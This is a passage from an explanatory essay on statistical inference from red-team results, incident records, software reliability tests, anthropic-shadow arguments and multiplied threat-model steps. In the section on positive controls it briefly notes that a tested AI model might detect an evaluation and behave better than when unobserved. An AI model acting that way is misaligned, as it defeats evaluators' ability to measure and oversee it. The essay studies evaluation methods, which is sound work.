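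What if the red team finds nothing? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out from the likelihood ratio. (She works at APIsec Research Labs, so she has a professional interest in security testing.) Suppose a system gives a harmful answer either to a share p of requests or to half that share, and we want to know which. If n independent requests all produce harmless answers, the likelihood ratio for the higher rate is:

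((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

Her main example has 520 requests, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench, and compares rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. The likelihood ratio for a clean result is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean requests are enough to shift the odds tenfold, which would take the same person from 50% to 9%.

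The table compares each rate with half that rate.

| Higher rate | Chance of a clean result in 520 requests at that rate | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean requests | Clean requests needed to shift the odds tenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the most that one result can shift the odds for a given number of test requests. With 100,000 requests, a clean result can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, she says developers should stop asking for bigger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

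Her arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on which two rates are compared. The same 520 requests without a harmful answer that barely distinguish 0.1% from 0.05% lower the odds of 1% against 0.05% by a factor of about 140. They also give an upper limit, since a true rate above 0.57% would have produced at least one harmful answer more than 95% of the time. A clean result of this size is therefore good evidence against a high rate but barely helps distinguish between low ones. Ruling out a high rate may be enough if the harm is a rude reply, but not if it is help with a weapon.

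Kaur also says that for 520 requests, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer when the harm rate is above about 0.13%. This is true of the size of the shift, but both results can favour the lower of two possible rates. If the possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, one harmful answer in 520 favours 0.5% by a factor of almost seven, because we would expect about five harmful answers at 1% and two or three at 0.5%.

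All these figures assume independent requests. Real test sets often contain many variants of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of variants and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 requests count as about 274 independent ones. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would then shift the odds by a factor of about 4 instead of nearly 14.

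The correction matters even more for human experts. An expert who tries a hundred things, each based on what happened before, has carried out only one trial in Kaur's sense. One outside company spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from that model alone. This is useful evidence, but far less than 6,500 independent trials would provide.

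A red-team result is evidence about the testers as well as the system. Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed attempts against one system are no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would imply a success rate below about 0.05% for attempts of the same kind, but they would set no limit on the success rate of kinds that nobody tried.

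### Attacks that work on everything

A powerful attack method might seem to make a clean result more convincing. Kaur shows that power alone isn't enough. Suppose a method succeeds with probability q₁ against an unsafe model and q₀ against a safe one. When it fails, the likelihood ratio for "unsafe" is:

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If the method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, so one failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. In the example with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean requests to lower the odds that much. But if the method succeeds against 90% of both, the ratio is 0.1/0.1, or one, so a failed attempt doesn't change the odds. If the figures are 90% and 85%, even five independent failed attempts divide the odds by less than eight.

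An attack may succeed against a safe model because the judge flags harmless answers, or because the requests are for things that do no harm, as with the dating apps. An attack success rate measured only on unsafe models would be 90% in all three cases, so it would not distinguish them.

Testers can estimate q₁ by running their method on a model they know to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. She says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the method succeeds against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be safe. A positive control can also mislead if the real target detects the test and behaves better than the control did.

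### What patching leaves behind

Developers usually fix what a red team finds and then ask for another round. Suppose a system has 100 faults, meaning distinct ways to make it misbehave. In each round, the team finds each of 80 easy faults with probability 0.9 and each of 20 hidden ones with probability 0.1. The developer then patches everything the team found, without creating new faults. On average:

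| Round | Faults found | Easy faults left | Hidden faults left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 74 | 8 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 14.6 |

The number of faults found falls by 97% between the first round and the third, but about 15 remain, nearly all of them hidden. Extrapolating from the last two rounds would suggest that the team would find less than one more fault, however long it continued. Patching has removed the faults that this team is good at finding, so its failure to find more is mainly evidence of the team's limits rather than of a nearly clean system.

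The red team would find about 1.5 faults in a fourth round and about 1.3 in a fifth. It would need seven more rounds to find half of the remaining hidden faults. An attacker who is only as good as the red team has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of them in one round.

The split into two kinds is artificial, but real faults do differ in this way. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found significant differences in how often people independently rediscovered different types of security flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers. More severe flaws were rediscovered more often. If that is also true of AI systems, the faults that survive patching may be less serious on average than those the team found first.

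### New teams and planted faults

The simplest remedy is to bring in people who search differently. Suppose a new team joins after the third round in the example, and it finds hidden faults with probability 0.9 and easy ones with probability 0.1. It will find about 13 faults, and the jump from two to 13 will show that the earlier decline was misleading. A new team that thinks like the old one will find one or two, which will be falsely reassuring. This supports holding open competitions, where hundreds of people try their own ideas. CAISI recommends them particularly for models that already resist the known attacks.

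Another way is to plant faults and count how many the testers find, which *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions as an established idea in software security. The planted faults must be as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose a developer plants ten easy faults before the first round and the team finds nine. The developer concludes that the team finds 90% of faults, so the 74 real ones it found must be out of about 82, leaving about eight. In fact, 26 remain. Planting a realistic mixture would have given the right answer, but the developer would need to know what the hidden faults are like to do so.

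### Estimating what nobody has found

Two teams can also search the same version separately, with no patching until both have finished. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains the method with animals. Biologists catch and tag n₁ animals, release them, and later catch n₂, of which n₁₂ have tags. If the second catch is a fair sample, the share of it with tags is about the same as the share of the whole population with tags, so the population is about:

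N = n₁ × n₂ / n₁₂

For faults, n₁₂ is the number that both teams found. The developer therefore needs a record of which teams found each fault, and the method assumes that the teams' finds are independent. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) states both requirements for inspectors looking for defects in products.

In the example with 100 faults, two teams with the same strengths will each find 74 faults, including 65 that both find. The estimated total is 74 × 74 / 65, or about 84. Together the teams have found 83 different faults, so about one appears to be left, when there are 17.

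The error has the same source as the errors with layers of protection. Faults that are easy for one team to find are also easy for the other, so the teams share 65 faults instead of the about 55 they would share if their finds were independent. This makes the estimate too low by that ratio.

A weaker second team can give a better estimate. If it finds half of the faults of each kind, it will find 50, 37 of which the first team also found, and the formula gives 74 × 50 / 37 = 100, the true total. If its strengths are the opposite of the first team's, as with the new team above, the formula gives about 214, which is much too high. Developers who can't tell how alike their teams are should be wary of a low estimate.

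Testers can estimate the chance of running into a remaining defect instead of counting how many remain. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, argue that this chance is more useful to know before a release, because ten defects in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. They use an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It is the number of defects reported exactly once, divided by the total number of reports. If 20 defects in 500 reports have come up only once, the chance that the next report concerns a new defect is about 4%.

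Their upper bound holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. The reports also have to come from ordinary users. With reports from a red team, the estimate is of how likely that team is to find something new. For the team in the patching example, that likelihood would be low enough to seem reassuring.

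Stopping when the estimated chance of meeting a new kind of failure looks low enough creates a further selection effect, because testers tend to stop when luck has made the estimate too low. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, avoid this by using an upper limit that has a stated probability of holding throughout testing. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to be 95% confident that the chance of meeting a new kind in the next session was below 10%.

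Their guarantee requires the test tasks to come from real use, or to differ from it in a known way. This requirement can't be met when attackers choose their own tasks. The answer also depends on which failures count as the same kind, since broader categories leave less to discover. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good's estimate to machine learning more generally, treats the choice of categories as a key step.

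### Publishing the denominators

Outsiders can't do any of these calculations without knowing how many attempts produced a result. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. Even exact numbers can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had led its old model Claude 2 to give a response worse than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so readers can't calculate how often a user would get one.

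VentureBeat found similar gaps in later documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 report did not show how attack success rates changed with repeated attempts, and Google's Gemini 3 report gave improvements over earlier models but no absolute rates.

To interpret a fall in the number of faults found, readers also need to know how much effort went into the search. If a team found 74 faults in 1,000 hours and nine in the next 100, it was finding them faster than before. Another useful ratio is the share of known faults that the developer has fixed. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) says that most organisations already know how many faults they have found and fixed, but rarely calculate the ratio when they decide on a release. The ratio covers only known faults, so in the patching example it is 100% after every round.

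Outsiders can check Anthropic's conclusion about Fable 5.1 because the full counts are available. Attackers succeeded in four of the 5,471 runs that the model handled itself (0.07%) and in one of the 1,653 that went to the older model (0.06%). Anthropic concludes that handing requests over does not make the system less robust, and the two rates are almost equal. But one success in 1,653 independent runs is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 0.34%, so attacks on the older model could still succeed more than four times as often.

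## What can be learned from a record that holds only failures, or only successes?

A red-team report that gives the number of successful attacks but not the number of attempts records only failures. Most accident records also contain only failures, because people seldom list the occasions when nothing happened. The test records of safety-critical software often contain only successes, since engineers usually approve such software only after a long run without a failure. For a few hazards, the record could contain only successes, because nobody would have survived a failure.

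### The O-rings of the Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a booster rocket joint that rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep closed. The evening before the launch, people from NASA and Thiokol, which made the boosters, had spent three hours on the telephone discussing the morning's forecast of 31°F (about −1°C). The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and some of them expected cold rubber to be harder and to seal more slowly.

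Cherry's *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students, reprints the introduction to a 1989 article by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley. The introduction describes a chart the participants used, which showed the seven earlier flights on which heat or hot gas had affected O-rings in these joints. The coldest of the seven had the most affected rings, the warmest had two, and the five in between had one each. The points formed a U, and the participants concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. Cherry speculates that if the warmest flight had had one affected ring instead of two, the participants might have reached the right answer from the same chart.

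The chart left out the flights without damage, because people thought that those flights had no bearing on the effect of temperature. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* put them back:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage | Share with damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 100% |
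| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 15% |

Of the seven flights with damage, four were cold and three were warm, so those flights alone show no obvious pattern. They give the probability that a flight was cold given that it had damage, which is 4/7, but NASA needed the probability of damage given that a flight was cold. Calculating that also requires the 17 flights without damage. All of them were warm, so only 4 of the 24 flights were cold, and damage occurred on all 4 of those but on only 3 of the 20 warm flights.

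If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage only about one time in 300. The evidence is slightly weaker than that, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. Four flights are also too few to support the Commission's conclusion that damage was almost certain below 65°F. Even if each flight had only a 50% chance of damage, all four would be damaged one time in 16.

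A shuttle can survive damage to a ring. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used data from 23 of the earlier launches to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in these joints. Their estimate was at least 13% at 31°F and at least 2% at 60°F. The first figure is quite uncertain because it extrapolates to 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. Still, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the estimated risk to less than a sixth of its level at 31°F.

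It's unclear whether the complete chart would have stopped the launch. The engineer Roger Boisjoly argued from the physical evidence that temperature mattered. In its final recommendation, Thiokol wrote that colder rings would take longer to seal, but also called the temperature data "not conclusive".

### What AI incident databases leave out

Public databases of AI incidents resemble the first chart. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor collect events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, mainly from news reports. An event gets in only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with an AI and considers it worth publishing. The databases omit uses in which nothing went wrong and most of the harms that a safeguard prevented.

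The expected number of entries is therefore a product of three things:

entries = number of uses × chance of harm per use × chance that a harm gets recorded

Suppose people use a kind of system 100 million times in one year, one use in 100,000 does harm, and the database records a tenth of the harms. It gains 100 entries. The next year, people use the system 300 million times and only one use in 200,000 does harm, but journalists have become more interested, so the database records 15% of the harms and gains 225 entries. The yearly count has more than doubled, although each use is half as likely to do harm. A rising number of incidents may well mean that total harm is rising, which matters too, but it doesn't show that the systems are getting worse.

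The same gap makes it hard to judge a safeguard. Suppose that 80 of 100 recorded incidents involved systems with a certain filter. If 95% of all use goes through the filter, incidents are nearly five times as common per use without it as with it. If only half of all use goes through it, they are four times as common with it. The incident count fits both cases. Reading the reports more closely won't show which is true, because each of those 80 reports describes a filter that failed, just as every accident report on a layered system describes failed layers.

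The databases are still good evidence for other purposes, even as they are. One well-documented case refutes the claim that a kind of failure cannot happen. The number of entries, after duplicates and errors are removed, is a minimum for the number of harms. Developers can also check whether their own safeguards would have stopped each case. If two kinds of failure occur in the same product during the same months, the ratio of their counts is a fair estimate of the ratio of their risks, because the number of uses cancels out. This holds only if both kinds are equally likely to make the news.

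A database could fill the gap by logging a random sample of ordinary uses instead of every harmless one. In the filter example, a sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate the share of ordinary uses that went through the filter to within about three percentage points. Epidemiologists do the same when they compare patients with a sample of healthy people. AI companies have the logs needed to draw such a sample, but outsiders generally don't. The comparison would still be observational, and companies may put filters on their riskiest products, which would make the filters look less effective than they are.

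The overlap between two databases can be used to estimate how many incidents both have missed, much as biologists estimate an animal population by tagging and recapturing animals. The estimate will probably be too low, because both databases rely largely on the same newspapers and so tend to miss the same events.

### A run without failures

All 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger accident returned, so by that measure the record held only successes. Thiokol and NASA treated the damaged rings as acceptable partly for that reason. They calculated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and later lowered this maximum to 0.070. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. That shuttle also returned, and the top-level review before a later flight did not mention that the damage had exceeded the prediction. The Rogers Commission found that the two organisations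 accepted growing risks apparently because they had got away with it the last time. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this to Russian roulette.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for someone who starts with no idea of the success rate. After n successes in n independent trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 24 successful flights, this is 25/26, or 96%, which leaves a 4% chance of disaster on the next one. The formula also treats all flights as alike, so it doesn't account for how a launch at 31°F differed from the earlier ones.

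For software that runs continuously, they assume a constant but unknown failure rate λ, so that the chance of running t₀ hours without a failure is e^(−λt₀). Suppose that all values of λ seem equally plausible beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the plausibility of each value is proportional to e^(−λt₀), so high rates have become unlikely. The chance of surviving another t hours is e^(−λt) averaged over what remains, which is:

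P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. It has a 99% chance of lasting another 10 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000.

The record in this case is complete, so there is no selection effect. The run is weak evidence only because it is short compared with what people want to conclude from it. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An assessor who starts from ignorance would have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it even a 50% chance of getting through the next billion.

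Prior knowledge can make up the difference, but it takes a lot. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior knowledge acts like extra hours without a failure. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more failure-free hours needs prior knowledge equivalent to the other 999,000, so the test contributes almost nothing. The model is arguably too pessimistic, since treating all failure rates as equally plausible gives enormous weight to very unreliable systems, but Littlewood and Strigini argue that objections like this can't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

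### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

An assessor rarely has enough evidence to say how plausible every possible failure rate is. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, considers all the prior distributions consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the least support to the claim in question.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example with an assessor who is 75% confident that a program fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The assessor wants to show that it fails on at most one in 10,000. In the worst case, the good 75% sits exactly at one in 100,000, and the other 25% sits just above one in 10,000. A program that narrowly misses the target is the unacceptable program that a clean run is least able to expose. After n demands without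 a failure, the odds that the program meets the target are:

3 × (0.99999 / 0.9999)^n

By Bayes' rule, with starting odds of 3 to 1, reaching 95% confidence takes about 20,500 clean demands and reaching 99% takes about 38,900. Far fewer would be enough if the unacceptable programs were mostly much worse than the target, but the assessor has no evidence that they are.

Other researchers had solved special cases of this problem, often by seemingly unrelated methods. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an explicit general solution for the chance that a program will handle its next m demands correctly. The solution allows any number of stated beliefs and any number of past failures.

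They also show how much the usual simplifying assumptions about the prior matter. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally plausible needs 4,602 clean demands to be 99% sure that the program will handle the next 46. If the assessor keeps only three pieces of this prior, the probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or higher, the worst case requires 46,861 clean demands, about ten times as many. Most of the apparent strength of the 4,602 clean demands came from the exact shape of the prior, for which there may have been no evidence.

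The most cautious prior depends on the claim being made. The 4,602 clean demands also give a 90% chance of handling the next 500 demands and an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000. With the worst-case prior for each claim, the number of clean demands needed rises to 49,322 for the first and 51,882 for the second.

A single failure can make a claim of high reliability impossible to support. Suppose the assessor has said how likely the program is to be very reliable, but not how much of that probability is for a program with no faults. In the worst case, all of that probability is for a program with no faults. One failure proves that this program has faults, so it removes all the probability that the program is very reliable, and no number of later successes can restore it. Salako and Muhammad point out that this is not excessive caution, because the assessor never gave a reason to believe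 in programs that are very good but imperfect.

The same method can give encouraging results if there is evidence that a program may be perfect. Suppose the assessor is 50% confident that it contains no faults and has no idea how bad it is otherwise. After a run without failures, the worst-case chance of surviving another run of the same length is about 83%, compared with 50% for an assessor who starts from ignorance. If the assessor is 90% confident, it is about 97%. This could help with a short program that engineers have examined line by line, but probably not with systems based on machine learning. Salako and Zhao say that nobody can expect self-driving car software to be free of faults.

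### Tests that resemble one another

These calculations treat every test as independent, but failures can cluster. A self-driving car that meets a sudden change in road conditions may make several mistakes in a row, and a program may keep failing once an error has corrupted its memory. Successes can also cluster if the test cases are all easy or if the program that checks the answers misses failures.

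Salako and Zhao use a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous test failed, and the assessor may doubt whether the tests are independent. They find that a long run of tests without a failure can eventually lower the assessor's confidence.

For example, their assessor, who has 75% confidence in a failure rate of one in 100,000, could split the other 25% between two possibilities. With probability 20%, the program fails on one demand in 10,000 and the tests are independent. With probability 5%, it has the same failure rate, but the outcomes are so strongly correlated that if the first test succeeds, all the others do too.

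| Clean tests | Probability that the program is good |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% |
| 20,000 | 89% |
| 40,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 43% |

If the tests are independent, the successes at first count against the bad program, and by 40,000 it is unlikely that the program is the bad one. But even the good program should fail about once in 100,000 demands, so after 300,000 tests without a failure, something is probably wrong with the testing. If the good program were perfect instead, we would expect a clean run of any length, and confidence would level off at about 94%. More tests of the same kind could not raise it further, because a perfect program and a useless test produce the same record.

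In some cases, a record with a few isolated failures supports more confidence than a record with none, because the failures show that the tests can detect something. Salako and Zhao also warn that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in a system will find testing futile, since good results will eventually count against the system.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and say that faster computers have made much longer simulated tests feasible. As the number of tests stops being the limit, doubts about whether the test equipment and the checking program can be trusted matter more. Littlewood and Strigini also correct readers who had credited them with a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence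 available for it.

### When the system changes

A record without failures describes only the version of the program that produced it. After a failure, developers normally repair the fault, and they may want to restart the count as if the repaired program were new. Salako and Muhammad describe a stricter rule that Littlewood and Wright proposed in 1997. The assessor counts the failure together with the earlier successes and assumes that the repair made no difference. With the uniform prior, a program that fails on its 100th demand could qualify after 4,702 demands in total if the count restarts, but needs 9,229 under the stricter rule.

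Even this can be too lenient, because a repair may introduce a worse fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. They also give test data from a command and control system that developers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost 12-fold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults would each show up only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

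AI developers often replace a whole model rather than repair one fault, so they have to argue from the record of earlier models. The formula for a run of successes applies here too. If a company's last five models were all acceptably safe, and nothing else is known, the probability that the sixth will be safe is 6/7, or 86%. This assumes that the sixth model is a trial of the same kind as the first five. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and they considered the assumption optimistic even for conventional programs. The assumption is harder still to defend for a model marketed as able to do things its predecessors couldn't.

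### Failures that nobody could have recorded

Someone testing software can see it fail, but a person revived from cryonic storage could not have learned that civilisation had collapsed beforehand, and nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes past records misleading about the worst natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The "shadow" is the set of past catastrophes that would have prevented us from existing, which we therefore can't find in the geological record.

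In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets with these odds, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, only 50, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is therefore 5.5 times the frequency that survivors see.

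With P as the chance of the catastrophe and Q as the chance of surviving it, the frequency among survivors is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

As Q, the chance of surviving a catastrophe, approaches zero, so does the frequency of such catastrophes in the survivors' record, whatever their true probability P. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record gives no reason for confidence about events that would certainly have killed everyone. They apply this to the argument by the physicists Hut and Rees that particle accelerators are safe because the Earth has withstood more violent collisions from cosmic rays for about 4.5 billion years. Nobody would be here to discuss the question if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, so the Earth's survival doesn't show that these collisions are safe.

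Ćirković and colleagues accept that evidence from elsewhere can avoid the problem. For instance, astronomers can count the asteroids near the Earth today, and they can see supernovae in other galaxies whether or not a nearby one would have killed us.

### Survival is evidence too

The figure of 5.5 is correct for the planets, but Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that it is the wrong correction for a historical record, because it leaves out the evidence from survival itself. The inhabitants of dangerous planets seldom survive for long, so if we have, our planet is probably not very dangerous.

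Extending the example to 11 periods lets us compare the two effects. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11, and people find traces of exactly one eruption in all that time.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio for 1/11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that they survived | 39% | 9.9% | 0.26 |
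| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record with a single eruption is about four times more likely if eruptions are common, so someone who looks only at this row will think the record understates the danger. But survival itself is 281 times more likely if the chance of an eruption is lower, which more than offsets this. The overall ratio is 72 in favour of the lower chance, exactly what we'd get from 11 tosses of a coin that landed heads once, if the chance of heads were either 1/2 or 1/11.

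This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, because once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance that people survived all of them depends only on Q, not on how common eruptions are. Thomas illustrates this with a dog that sometimes barks when its owner's coin lands heads. If we already know how many heads there were, we learn nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence.

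Thomas also compares someone on Earth with an observer on Mars, where there are no eruptions. The Martian could have seen life on Earth die out, so there is no shadow for her, and she can estimate the danger from the Earth's record in the ordinary way. The person on Earth knows all the same facts, and Thomas sees no reason why the two should reach different conclusions, since these should depend on the evidence they have, whether or not they could have had other evidence. In the fish example from the first section, we learn nothing about small fish from a net that can't hold them. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of its holes would be good evidence that there are no small ones. Our long survival is evidence about the danger in the same way.

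*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on an effective altruism forum, likewise concludes that the straightforward estimate is probably fine. It acknowledges that, since so many clever people accept the anthropic shadow, its criticism may contain a mistake.

### Which observers count?

The dispute comes down to whether the first row of the table is evidence. There are assumptions on which it isn't.

Suppose the universe contains a huge number of planets like ours, and observers exist only on those that have survived all 11 periods. Suppose also that I should reason as if I were a random one of all the observers who exist. Then even if eruptions are common, some planets will survive, and every observer will find a history of survival. The first row drops out and the second remains, so the shadow is real. Bostrom's argument about the evolution of intelligent life, described in the first section,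 has this form. Hacking and White would object that our evidence is about this planet in particular, which was more likely to survive if eruptions are rare.

Either of two changes to these assumptions restores the result in the first row. One is to adopt the self-indication assumption, which holds that my existence is more probable if there are more observers. There would be 281 times as many inhabited planets if the chance of an eruption were 1/11, so my existence favours that hypothesis by the same factor. The other is to count observers whose existence does not depend on the eruptions, such as the Martians. If they greatly outnumber the survivors, I am about 281 times more likely to find myself a survivor rather than a Martian under the safer hypothesis.

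Thomas relies on neither change. He thinks people should match their confidence to the known chances in normal situations, regardless of how they would reason if they had forgotten who and where they were. He expects this view to be controversial, but it has an advantage over the alternative, under which the evidence from an ordinary coin could depend on how many people will exist if it lands heads. Unless there is an independent reason to accept that dependence, the observed frequency seems the better guide, and the Earth's long survival gives Hut and Rees some support after all.

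The choice matters more for some hazards than for others. Thomas discusses a 2005 estimate by Tegmark and Bostrom for vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy everything in its path. They tried to avoid the shadow by using the late formation of the Earth, and concluded with 95% confidence that such events typically happen no more than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas's simpler method gives 4.5 billion, less than twice as long. For natural extinction, the difference can be enormous. Our species' survival for 200,000 years favours a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million over a risk of 7 in 100,000 by a factor of about a million. If observers could not have appeared any sooner, correcting for the shadow would reduce this factor to one.

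Neither side can learn much from the past about dangers that people have only recently created. Ćirković and colleagues say that deep history is generally of little use for these. Advanced AI has existed for a few years without killing everyone, and on Thomas's view this counts fully as evidence. But under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no other knowledge could infer only an even chance of surviving a few more years, and only if the systems stayed the same.

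## How should a threat model multiply the steps to disaster?

The past is little help in predicting dangers that people have only just created, so forecasters often break the route to disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the probabilities. As with the layers in a safety case, the multiplication is correct if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. This is called the chain rule, and it holds for any number of steps, however they are related.

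The usual mistake is to multiply marginal probabilities instead of conditional ones. It is easy to make without noticing, because people tend to estimate every step while picturing the world they now expect, in which the earlier steps may well not have happened.

### Two worlds and five steps

Suppose a disaster takes five steps, and the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each step has a probability of 0.9 in a dangerous world and 0.1 in a safe one. The steps are independent within each world, but nobody knows which world we are in.

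Each step has a marginal probability of 0.5, and multiplying the five together gives 3%. The true probability of disaster is 0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5, or 30%. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Step | Probability of the dangerous world before this step | Probability of this step, given the earlier ones | Correct product so far | Product of the marginals so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
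| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 41% | 25% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89% | 37% | 13% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% | 33% | 6% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 90% | 30% | 3% |

Each step is nine times as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one, so each completed step multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by nine. After two steps, we can be almost sure which world we are in, and the remaining steps have a probability of about 0.9 each. (The kind of world has the same role here as the difficulty of a demand in the covariance formula for engineered layers.)

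The error grows with the number of steps. With ten steps, the marginals multiply to 0.1%, while the true figure is 17%.

Completing one step can also make later ones less likely. Suppose A and B each have a 50% chance overall, but A would alarm people enough to lower B's chance to 20%. The chance of both is then 10%, not the 25% we get by multiplying the marginal probabilities. Multiplying marginals doesn't always understate the risk, but it does whenever the main connection between the steps is a shared cause that makes all of them more likely.

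### Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

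Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists stages, multiplies their probabilities and gets a number much too small. He divides the fallacy into three parts.

The first mistake is multiplying absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver estimated Trump's chances in the spring, he pictured Trump as he seemed in August 2015 rather than as he would seem after winning until March. He says that even people who know they should condition find it hard to change their minds enough when they only imagine a surprise.

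The second mistake is overlooking other routes to the same outcome, which may make some of the listed stages unnecessary. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.

The third is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look unlikely. For example, if a 90% likely claim is broken into 20 steps, each step needs an average probability of about 99.5%. A cautious person who gives each step 95% will end up with 36%. Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more steps. He splits the markets' 74% into roughly 90% for Trump collecting enough delegates and 80% for him then winning at the convention, and says those two figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them.

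Silver's forecast is only one case, and events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. The people betting in March knew that Trump had passed four stages, but they also knew how easily he had passed them and against whom. Still, the gap between 25% and 74% is in the direction we would expect from the two-worlds example. If Silver had given the last two stages 74% together and kept 50% for each of the others, his forecast would have been 4.6%, nearly three times as high.

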